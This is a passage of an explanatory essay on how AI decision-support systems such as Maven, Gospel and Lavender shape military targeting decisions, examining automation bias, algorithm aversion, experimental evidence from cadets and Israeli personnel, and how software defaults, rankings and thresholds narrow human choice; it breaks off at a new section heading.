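# How AI can quietly reduce human control over military decisions, and how to detect it

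## How AI enters a military decision, and what losing agency means

A decision-support system is software that supplies information, rankings or recommendations to a person who makes the formal decision. Armed forces have used such software for decades, for example to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel load and speed. Older tools follow fixed rules and give the same output for the same input. Newer ones learn patterns from large volumes of data, and militaries use them to find targets, forecast what an enemy will do and suggest a response. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) sort these systems by main function into those that describe what the data show, those that predict what may happen and those that prescribe a course of action, though one product can do all three.

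An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. A decision-support system produces a display, a list or a paragraph of text, and a person has to act on it. United Nations talks on military AI have long concentrated on autonomous weapons. Nadibaidze and colleagues think this focus has drawn attention away from uses that may matter more. They also question the word "support" because some of these systems appear to reduce the human role.

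The best-known examples are American and Israeli. The Maven Smart System, a US platform built mainly by the software company Palantir, puts many intelligence feeds on one map, labels possible targets and carries a strike request from analyst to commander. Gospel, an Israeli system, marks buildings and other structures in Gaza as possible targets. Lavender, also Israeli, reportedly rates individuals from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Most public knowledge of Gospel and Lavender comes from journalists at +972 Magazine and Local Call, who interviewed Israeli military sources. The Israeli military says that both systems only cross-reference existing intelligence, and that human analysts identify the targets.

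Far more is public about Maven, and its use is growing. In October 2026 the US Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). A month earlier, the Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

### One nomination, from sensor to approval

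Suppose a drone films a long truck beside a farm building, and the truck may carry a missile launcher. The example is invented, but its steps, and what the software does at each, follow public accounts of US practice. US forces divide the pursuit of a fleeting target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the staff work behind these steps at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East.

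The staff work begins before anyone has seen the truck. A commander asks for options, and an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, with a no-strike list of places such as schools. Maven already selects at this stage, because it proposes entries by cross-referencing public sources with military databases. Mistakes made here can carry through to a strike. During the 2026 war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. The building had once been part of the military base next door. A fence had divided the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. Defense One infers that targets were being produced faster than they were being checked. That may be right, though a paper file could just as easily contain an outdated entry of this kind.

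The film of the truck now joins the other feeds. CENTCOM's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. No staff could look at it all. A satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. So computer-vision models scan the imagery first and draw a yellow box around anything they classify as a possible target. This is another stage of selection, and a person may never see a truck without a box. Users set some of the filters themselves, according to a Kentucky National Guard article on an artillery brigade's use of Maven, but the person reading the result may not be the one who set the filter.

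An analyst then accepts or rejects the label. The label's wording is a choice, since "launcher" and "long vehicle, load unclear" could both fit the same pixels. If the analyst accepts the label, the truck becomes a target nomination in a digital workbench. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes a January 2023 exercise in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps showed it could finish reviewing a sensitive target within two hours using such tools.

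Staff next filter the nominations down to lawful, valid targets, prioritize them and assign them to firing units. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes this sequence, drawing on the exercises in which the corps developed Maven. A specialist called a weaponeer matches the target with a munition. At this stage, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or batteries that could strike. In the public demonstrations, it compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The ranking depends on which factors are included, so an aircraft nine minutes away can rank above a slower one with a smaller warhead unless someone has made warhead size a factor.

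A former technology chief for Maven has said that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Defense One describes a smaller role for Claude, the Anthropic model that Maven was using when the Iran war began, saying that it gave no targeting recommendations directly and served as an interface to the other modules. But even an interface can influence analysts' judgment, because when it condenses thousands of detections into a paragraph, it also determines what the paragraph leaves out.

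A military lawyer tells the commander what consequences to expect from each possible strike. Public accounts describe this as human work, but a lawyer who works from the same file inherits the box, the label and the ranking. The request then goes up the chain of command for approval in the same software. US policy reserves the selection of targets for people, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) quotes CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Even if he is right, the approval can decide rather little. By one estimate that Nadibaidze and colleagues cite, intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting, so most of the work that shapes the decision is done before the request reaches the commander.

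CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence is that, in exercises, a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. This comparison shows a large gain in productivity but doesn't measure the quality of judgment.

### A definition of agency that someone can test

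Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, defines human agency as the ability to make choices and act. That suits a broad debate but gives a tester little to hold on to. A narrower definition is the degree to which a decision depends on the person's own judgment of the evidence and the alternatives. It breaks down into four conditions:

1. The person knows the real alternatives, including waiting, looking again and not striking.
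2. The person has the time and the evidence to judge them.
3. The person can refuse, in practice as well as on paper.
4. The person would have decided differently had their own reading of the evidence differed.

An inspector can check most of the first three conditions by looking at the screen, the clock and the unit's habits. The fourth is harder to check because it concerns what the person would have decided if they had read the evidence differently. We can write the decision as D(r, a), where r is the person's own reading of the evidence and a is the system's advice. The condition holds if a materially different r would produce a different D while a stayed the same. It fails if D changes only when a changes, because the person is then passing the advice along. It also fails if D changes with neither, as with a reviewer who rejects whatever the machine proposes.

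A single case yields only one D, so finding the answer takes many similar cases or a comparison with people working without the system. Also, r is not independent of a, because once an analyst has read the word "launcher", a blurred shape on a truck bed looks more like one. A judgment is free of that influence only if it is recorded before the advice appears, and even then the software may have chosen which image the analyst saw.

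Agreeing with a machine is therefore not a sign of lost agency. Suppose two analysts both approve the label on the truck. The first enlarges the image, finds the arm that raises the missile and sees two guard vehicles. She would have rejected the label if the arm had been a crane. The second sees the yellow box and clicks to approve without checking. The log shows two identical approvals, and both may be correct, but only the first analyst's approval depended on the evidence.

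Handing a task to software is not in itself a loss of agency either. A commander who has seen a system's error rate may decide to let it count vehicles on a stretch of road, with limits on that use and a date to review it. People no longer do the counting, but the commander chose to rely on the system and can reverse that choice. Drift involves no such decision. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Maven, describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, came round, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little view of why the machine had flagged each target. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) retells the story. It is one man's experience at second hand, and it doesn't establish whether the targets he accepted were wrong. He may have had good grounds for trusting the system, but at no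 point in the story did he or his unit decide to stop checking.

Software can also increase human agency. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, the programme behind the platform, recalled that before these tools people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If a system reduces the time analysts spend gathering data, and they use the time saved to weigh alternatives, the second condition is better met than before. The organisation decides whether analysts use that time to weigh alternatives or to work through more targets.

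### The terms for relying too much, or too little

Automation bias covers both errors of commission and errors of omission. The truck example illustrates these and the related terms.

| Term | Meaning | In the case of the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Relying on an automated system more than its accuracy or the task warrants | The analyst trusts the label over a clear picture of a crane |
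| Commission error | Acting on wrong advice from the system | The analyst nominates the crane as a launcher |
| Omission error | Failing to notice or act because the system gave no alert | A real launcher has no box, and the analyst scrolls past it |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting machine advice that deserved acceptance | After one false alarm the analyst dismisses a correct label |
| Calibrated reliance | Following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong | The analyst accepts labels on clear images and doubts those on dusty ones, where the model errs more |
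| Framing effect | A change in the decision that comes from how the same information appears | "80 percent likely a launcher" wins approval; "one chance in five that it is not" prompts a second look |
| Option set | The courses of action or targets that the decision-maker sees | Aircraft or artillery, with no entry for watching another hour |

Four terms help describe tests of human control. A first judgment is the answer a person records before seeing the system's advice. A planted error is a wrong recommendation that testers deliberately insert to see whether the reviewer catches it. An unaided group is a group of people who work on the same case without the system, for comparison. The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. A low rate can mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers are inattentive.

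A reviewer's reliance on a system can be well calibrated without the reviewer exercising agency. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and nobody can tell in advance which case is the bad one, accepting everything may be well calibrated, yet no single acceptance depends on the reviewer's reading of the evidence. That may be acceptable for counting trucks, but many people would want decisions about whom to kill to be judged case by case even if some accuracy were lost, and error statistics cannot settle that choice.

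### A change in kind, or an error to manage

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that agency is now distributed between people and machines. She argues that replacing people with machines in some tasks also creates new weaknesses, including people's long-documented difficulty in staying vigilant. Military planners, she says, assume a tidy division of labour in which people do what they are best at and machines do the rest. But the human and machine sides can't be separated, because the software reflects developers' choices and people's labelling of the data. Agency therefore lies in the interaction between people and machines, and ways of working together fall on a spectrum from those that leave more agency to the person to those that leave more to the machine.

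On this view, a human "in the loop", who must authorise the release of force, can have no real influence on the decision and still take the blame. The effect grows when several people and systems influence one another. Bode thinks a shift of control towards the machine may matter less in data processing than in nominating targets, so she does not object to every such shift, but she wants militaries to map where they occur. A later article, *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025), addresses concerns across a system's whole lifecycle. Anna Rosalie Greipl, a legal researcher in Geneva, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that these systems can frame decisions and steer action, often without the user's awareness. She doubts that giving people time to engage critically will be enough.

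The other view, held by Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and colleagues among others, is that the problem is mainly human error, which training, design and procedure can reduce. A CSET review of decision support for commanders takes this approach. It lists automation bias as a known weakness alongside confirmation bias and recency bias, and recommends remedies that armed forces already apply to other hazards. It recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system, that operators involved in lethal operations pass examinations, and that units renew their certification regularly. It also recommends that a designated officer record incidents and user mistakes, much as a safety officer records mishaps. A unit could start on any of these measures without first settling what agency is.

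The two camps' practical recommendations overlap. Bode asks for training and guidelines, and CSET wants to assess the human-machine team "as a single system". They disagree about whether a well-trained, unhurried reviewer regains their own judgment. For commission errors that seems plausible, since an analyst who has learned that the model fails in dust can look harder at dusty images. Training helps much less with omissions further up the chain, because it can't show a reviewer a truck that the software left out. That favours Bode's insistence on examining the whole chain. However, her spectrum has no units, and her brief reports no measurement of agency moving along it, so a commander who doubts that anything has shifted has little to check. With the four conditions, both sides can measure how far the reviewer's decision follows the evidence and identify who set the alternatives before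 the review began.

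## When people follow wrong advice or reject right advice

Both errors have cost lives. In 2003 Patriot air-defence batteries twice fired on friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces the accidents partly to an error in an automated decision aid and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes this as the opposite error, in which the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the Aegis combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

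Researchers disagree about whether military personnel will more often follow wrong AI advice or reject right advice. Lawyers and ethicists have mostly worried that officers will defer to the machine, while recent experiments with cadets and soldiers seem to show distrust. The disagreement arises partly because the experiments measured different things.

### How people come to rely on advice too much

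An analyst looking at the image of the truck without help has to work out what the object is, so she searches for a feature that would identify it, such as the arm that raises a missile. Once the software has labeled it "launcher", she only asks whether anything is wrong with the label, and a quick look that turns up nothing odd seems to answer that. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka called this a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people use the advice as a shortcut instead of looking. The analyst gathers less evidence that could contradict the software, so she can accept a wrong label without ever deciding to trust it over the evidence. In more severe cases, people see the contradicting evidence and still follow the advice.

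People are less likely to check a system with a good record. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was constantly very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Checking less is partly reasonable, because a check takes time and its expected benefit is roughly the chance that the advice is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the check would reveal the error and by the harm avoided. A reviewer who has opened 300 files and found nothing has evidence that errors are rare, which makes each further check less useful. But the harm from a wrong strike stays the same however rare errors are, so a level of checking that suits a spelling corrector may be far too low for a list of targets. When errors are rare, reviewers also get little practice in recognising them.

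A more accurate system can leave a larger share of its errors uncaught if reviewers come to trust it too much. The number of errors that get through depends on both how often the system is wrong and what share of its errors reviewers catch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system is wrong in 5 percent of its recommendations and that reviewers, who expect trouble, catch 70 percent of the errors. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong and 15 of those get through. An upgrade then cuts the error rate to 2 percent, and the reviewers relax until they catch only 10 percent of the errors. Now 20 recommendations are wrong and 18 get through. The chance that any one error goes uncaught has risen from 30 to 90 percent, and the total getting through has risen too. The upgrade reduces that total only if reviewers still catch more than a quarter of the errors. A commander therefore can't work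 out how many errors will get past review from the software's accuracy alone.

People may also skip checking a system's output because they have been told the system is good. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish trust, which comes from a person's own experience with a system, from confidence, which rests on outside assurances such as testing, norms and published reliability figures. An analyst can't retest a model herself, so she has to rely on some of these assurances, and often she is right to. It becomes a problem when she relies on a general assurance instead of checking the image in front of her. "Extensively tested" describes performance over many images, and the model may do badly on the kind she is looking at.

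People also rely on advice more when they doubt their own ability at a task. In experiments that Leah Chong and colleagues published in 2022, people often blamed themselves for failures that a poorly performing AI had caused, so they kept relying on it.

### Why people reject good advice

People who have seen a system fail tend to distrust it afterwards, even if it is normally very reliable. People who are sure of their own skill dismiss both correct and incorrect advice. People also tend to be more cautious about algorithms when the stakes of a decision are higher.

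Blame may also matter. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people condemn a harmful act more than an equally harmful failure to act. Kahn and colleagues use this to explain why people in public debate worry more about automation bias than about aversion. This tendency could also influence a reviewer directly, because refusing a strike that should have gone ahead is easier to defend than approving one that killed the wrong people. In air defence the incentives can be reversed, because a crew that holds fire may be killed.

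Kahn and colleagues reason that someone who strongly over-trusts a system can't also be averse to it, but that someone who doesn't over-trust it isn't necessarily averse. That seems right for a single recommendation. Over a day's work, though, the same reviewer can make both errors, accepting bad labels in the morning and then rejecting good ones in the afternoon after one embarrassing false alarm. Measuring only the reviewer's average trust would hide this change.

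### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The samples represent each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they represent only city dwellers. Most earlier experiments on the subject were small and American, and few concerned military uses.

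Participants had to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wing, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail. They first practised on five images, with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then judged ten test images, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. After giving a first answer for each test image, they read a message with the opinion of a team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The message also stated whether this adviser had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them. Participants could then keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

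The researchers expected people's reliance on AI to depend on how much they knew about it. People who knew nothing would be wary, people who knew a little would trust it too much because they felt they understood it but couldn't see its limits, and people who knew a lot would fall in between. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners are overconfident. The results fitted this pattern. People with the least background were slightly more averse to AI, while automation bias appeared at low levels of knowledge and levelled off at higher ones. The difficulty of the image, general trust in AI and the adviser's stated competence also affected reliance.

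People at the upper end of the curve, with "high background" scores, were mostly well-informed members of the public, not specialists who know how a particular targeting model fails. The score was weighted 40% on experience, 40% on familiarity and 20% on knowledge. A person could gain experience points by having some programming skill, or by having used a translation app and recognising it as AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The researchers also didn't assign participants a level of knowledge, so some other trait of people who follow AI news could explain part of the pattern. Even so, a unit that gives soldiers half a day's introduction to AI has some reason to test whether the training has moved them from wariness to overconfidence.

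### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the test to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. The director of their compulsory international relations course invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the test for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

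The researchers had reasons to expect either outcome. Officers might over-rely on AI because modern combat rewards speed, because they know their own limits in a fast fight, or because few understand AI at a technical level. Cadets might over-rely on it less because West Point teaches them about military technology and responsible work with AI, and they expect to use such tools when lives are at stake.

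In the easier rounds with machine advice, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. The two groups rejected right advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does little to reduce their aversion to machine advice.

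The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5 percent of cases) than when told that its testing was unfinished (4.6 percent). For civilians the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to either group. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' pattern as a sign of justified confidence, and outside the laboratory it would be a good habit to trust a tested adviser more. But in the experiment the researchers randomised both the claim about testing and whether the advice was right, so the two were unrelated. The cadets had no way to check the claim, and officers with the same habit could be misled if such a claim were false.

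### What the West Point percentages count

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the easier rounds with machine advice. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. The table gives the published counts as shares of a smaller set of rounds, assuming an even split between right and wrong advice.

| Easier rounds with machine advice | Cadets | Civilians |
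|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds with wrong advice (estimate) | 258 | 796 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of wrong-advice rounds (estimate) | 8% | 18% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| As a share of right-advice rounds (estimate) | 89% | 90% |

The estimates of 8 and 18 percent agree with the study's own regression, which used only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. It predicts an error in 8.3 percent of these rounds for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3). Civilians still erred about twice as often as cadets, but cadets gave in to wrong advice about one time in twelve rather than one in twenty-five. Even that rate is a little low,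 because its denominator includes rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the wrong advice, leaving no answer to switch.

The figure for aversion has a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues define following the advice as switching one's answer to match it. On a literal reading of that definition, a cadet who correctly calls an aircraft friendly, reads the same answer from the machine, and keeps her own has rejected correct advice, because she didn't switch.

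The published counts show that some agreement must have been counted as rejection. Cadets are recorded as rejecting right advice in 229 of the roughly 258 rounds in which the machine was right. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers were wrong in at least 89 percent of those rounds. But the same cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice images correctly, and tossing a coin would give 50 percent. So in most of the rounds the study counts as aversion, the cadet probably already agreed with the machine.

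The published totals aren't enough to calculate the true rate, but we can make a rough estimate for the cadets. If their first answers in the easier rounds were right as often as during practice, about 59 of the 258 rounds with right advice began with a wrong answer. The cadets switched to the right answer in 29 of these and rejected the advice in the other 30 or so, about half. On the same assumption, they gave up a right answer for a wrong one in about 10 percent of the rounds where that could happen. This would mean they were fairly good at telling helpful corrections from harmful ones but leaned towards their own first answer. That lean may have nothing to do with machines, since a person who never changes an answer would reject every correction, good or bad, whoever offered it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in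 one's first answer.

The same flaw affects the comparison between the groups. People who are good at identifying aircraft will more often be right before they get the advice, and the study counts each correct answer they keep as aversion. The nearly identical rates of 44 and 45 percent could therefore hide a real difference.

It also isn't clear that the civilians' switches were automation bias. Their average practice score was 52 percent on a choice between two answers, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing does no worse, on average, by taking advice that is right half the time. However, the regression showed no effect of practice score on the error, though five images are a coarse measure of skill.

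The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task doesn't depend on technical knowledge and that the average person has probably learned little about AI since then. Yet they attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure to such tools since 2022. A 2025 survey of students might have produced results closer to the cadets' or further from them.

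The researchers favour training as the explanation but say they can't prove it. The cadets also differed from the civilians in nationality, selection, reasons for taking care, and how well they did the task. If lessons about AI were the cause, one might expect people in the combined sample with more AI background to make fewer errors, but the regression showed no such relation. It tested only for a linear one, though, so it would have missed a curve of the kind Horowitz and Kahn describe.

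The study also gives conflicting totals for how often people changed their answers in advised rounds. Its summary tables show 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, while the text gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent. Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference. The ratio between the groups is similar either way, so it is safer to rely on than the percentages themselves.

The experiment didn't measure omission errors. Participants who received no advice had no chance to revise, so it couldn't show whether people become less alert when the machine gives no advice.

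### Israeli personnel and strike approvals

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky came closer to the real decision in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by rebuilding the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the plan. Participants would assess target intelligence from either an AI or human analysts, and the researchers would test whether people deferred more to the AI because it seemed objective, or less because of its limits and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable.

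*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and the paper's abstract, reproduced in security technologist Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

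This is important evidence against the idea that the label "AI" is enough to make soldiers compliant. The participants were military personnel deciding whether to approve a strike, and there were far more of them than there were cadets. Shereshevsky fairly complains that legal writers have repeated the idea so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without being tested. He also calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

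But comparing sources can't show whether people accept wrong advice. If officers reviewed the same 100 mistaken strike files twice, once under a machine's name and once under a human analyst's, they might approve 50 when they believed a machine had prepared them and 60 when they believed a person had. By the Israeli study's measure, these officers would be averse to the algorithm, even though they approved half of the mistaken files they attributed to it. The comparison measures which source people prefer, but automation bias and algorithm aversion depend on whether the advice deserved acceptance. To test for either, researchers need recommendations they know to be right or wrong.

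The lower approval rate might not be aversion in the strict sense. An officer can ask a human analyst how he knows something and expect an answer, but cannot do the same with an unexplained machine output. Reluctance to kill bystanders based on that output may be good judgment. More detail closed the gap, which fits this reading, since the officers may have disliked the lack of evidence. It is equally possible that the detail made the recommendation more persuasive regardless of its merits.

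A commenter on Schneier's post described more of the paper. By this account, the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data with each strike, and approval was higher among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary. If so, participants were not simply passing along the machine's output, since the decision varied with the person making it. But agency requires people to decide based on their reading of the evidence, not on a wish for revenge. Another commenter wondered whether soldiers take more care when they know researchers are watching, a concern that applies to every experiment of this type.

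### Two experiments in which people gave way

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Their participants, who were not soldiers, saw a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol as friend or enemy. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to classify it from memory and decide whether to fire. After the participant's first answer, a robot gave an opinion that was in fact random. When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their answers, and they became much less accurate than they had been at first. Their confidence also rose when the robot agreed and fell when it disagreed.

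Because the robot's opinions were random, this experiment shows that people accepted worthless advice, which the Israeli comparison could not show. But the participants didn't know the robot was guessing, and someone who only vaguely remembers a briefly shown image has some reason to listen to a second observer. The experiment shows how easily bad advice can replace an uncertain judgment, but it shows less about people who can still look at the picture.

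*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026), studied the use of language models rather than military targeting. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved short puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Consulting the chatbot made people more confident, even after errors. A time limit in one experiment, and payment and feedback in another, changed overall performance but did not remove the pattern. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting the machine's answer with little scrutiny.

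These puzzles had nothing to do with war, and a wrong answer harmed nobody, but the form of the advice is relevant. A staff officer who asks a language model for a summary receives fluent prose, much as these participants did, and may not form his own view first. The puzzles also contained everything needed to find the answer, so having the evidence on the screen wasn't enough to make people use it.

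### What could reconcile the results

Much of the difference between these results comes from whether participants had committed to an answer before getting advice and whether they had the evidence to check it. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants had committed to an answer and had seen enough of the aircraft to work out the right one, and they rarely changed their minds. Holbrook's participants had also committed to an answer but no longer had the evidence, and they usually gave way when the robot disagreed. Shaw and Nave's participants had the evidence in front of them but could consult the chatbot before settling on an answer, and many adopted what it told them. People seem to resist wrong advice best when they have the evidence and have already made their own judgment. No single military experiment has varied both conditions, so this is an inference from studies that differ in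 many other ways.

The West Point counts offer some support. If the advice was right half the time, cadets changed their answers in roughly 9 or 10 percent of the easier rounds with machine advice. The study's summary table gives 14 percent for easier and harder advised rounds combined. If the table is correct, cadets must have changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, some of which hid an identifying feature completely.

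Targeting software often meets neither condition. A computer-vision model draws a box around a possible target before the analyst has formed a view, and a commander who receives a target nomination may see a summary instead of the footage. In this respect, real targeting work is more like the experiments in which people deferred to the advice.

High stakes are the usual explanation for the Israeli result, and aversion there did grow with the expected harm to civilians. But stakes can't be the whole explanation, because Holbrook's participants were also deciding whether to kill, though only in a simulation. High stakes may also make people reluctant to strike rather than reluctant to trust a machine, and the two look the same when the machine's information supports a strike. An experiment could separate them by having the machine advise against striking. Officers who distrust the machine should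 then be more willing to strike, while officers who fear killing civilians should readily accept its advice.

If that is right, different people may make the two errors. An analyst who labels vehicles handles many items, each with little visible consequence, and would be more inclined to accept the AI's advice. The officer who approves the strike sees the estimate of civilian deaths beside the request, and would be more inclined to refuse. A force could then have automation bias in its labelling and aversion in its approvals. The officer's caution would do little to correct wrong labels, because by then they look like established facts.

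Time pressure probably increases reliance on AI. Horowitz and Kahn thought earlier research had established this so firmly that they proposed no new hypothesis about it. But a cadet with ten seconds for one aircraft has a different task from an officer with a queue of files. Press reports of approvals within seconds in Gaza, which Kahn and colleagues doubt, concern the officer's kind of task.

The results may also depend on who took part. More cadets than civilians found AI exciting, but on balance the cadets disagreed that it is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. That mix of enthusiasm and caution could make for careful users, but it may be particular to young people at a selective academy who had never used a targeting system in their work. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the test with non-commissioned officers, mid-career officers and other services, who may be more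 or less prone to either error.

These experiments differ most from daily work in the machine's accuracy. In the aircraft test the advice was wrong about half the time, and Holbrook's robot gave random advice. No armed force would keep such a system. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and had ten test images, too few for anyone to get used to being told the right answer. The process that Lyell and Coiera describe, in which consistent accuracy leads people to check less, could not develop in that time. The cadets' error rate of 8 percent may therefore understate how often the same people would err after six months with a system that is nearly always right.

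These experiments also tested people one at a time. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures can require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer who follows such a rule will approve the same wrong targets as a biased reviewer. An experiment on individuals would miss the cause, because it lies with the commanders who wrote the rule. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying whole teams instead.

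## Shaping the choice before a person sees it

The experiments on cadets and soldiers measured how people respond to advice about a case when researchers have already chosen the case, the possible answers and the wording. In a headquarters, software and the people who configure it make many of those choices. An officer can weigh everything on the screen carefully, show no automation bias, and still reach a decision that the software's settings had largely determined.

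### Seven ways to steer a free choice

The simplest way to shape a choice is to leave out an option. A planning tool offers a colonel two ways to deal with an enemy air-defence battery, bombing it or shelling it. Jamming its radar for six hours would also let her helicopters pass, but nobody entered the jamming unit in the tool's list of resources. She compares the two options fairly and picks the better one. Comparing them more carefully wouldn't help, because nothing on the screen shows that an option is missing.

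Ranking affects which items people read, even though it removes none. Suppose a targeting cell has 60 nominations and time to examine 15 before the aircraft take off. If the software sorts by confidence, the cell spends its time on tanks, which the model recognises easily. If it sorts by danger to friendly troops, the cell starts with a blurred shape that may be a rocket launcher. Either way, 45 nominations go unread, and the sorting rule determines which ones.

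A threshold is the score at which software raises an alert. In an invented example, 1,000 vehicles use a road in a day and 20 of them are rocket launchers. With a high threshold, the model marks 15 vehicles, 12 of them launchers. With a lower one, it marks 78, of which 18 are launchers. The lower threshold finds six more launchers but adds 57 false alarms. A commander should decide how many extra false alarms to accept for each additional launcher found, but the threshold may be set in a configuration file that a contractor last edited before the unit deployed.

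Defaults take effect unless someone changes them. A strike form might open with "engage now" already selected. To choose "keep watching", an officer has to clear three fields and type a reason. She is free to do so, but it takes several minutes instead of one click, and at two in the morning she may have ten forms waiting.

Labels change what people do next. When a radar operator is tracking an aircraft that doesn't answer the radio, he tries to find out what it is if the software marks it "unknown", but starts thinking about whether to shoot if the software marks it "hostile". People may also stop using the "unknown" category once a machine offers an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could withhold judgment. The rate at which they did so fell from 0.35 to 0.01 when AI advice appeared automatically and, with money at stake, from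 0.39 to 0.07. The experiment didn't involve radar, but it suggests that operators may respond to a confident label in the same way.

A system can present the same calculation as an instruction or a description. A warship's display could read "engage track 14" or "track 14 is descending towards the ship". The instruction already includes a judgment that the danger outweighs the risk of a mistake, whereas the description leaves that judgment to the captain.

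Finally, a precise number can make a guess look like a measurement. Suppose a damage model gives 3.7 expected civilian deaths for a night strike on a warehouse. If it instead gave "between 0 and 15, depending on whether the night shift is working", the officer would know to find out whether it is.

Designers cannot entirely avoid shaping the choice, because every list has an order and every alarm has a threshold. The same design features can also protect judgment, for instance if a form defaults to "keep watching" or a list puts doubtful items first. Human staffs steer decisions too, and many commanders have been briefed on one workable option and two weak ones. But a commander can ask the briefing officer what he left out. A software setting omits the same things in every headquarters that uses the product, and often nobody in the room knows the setting exists.

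### Recommendations and flags in an emergency

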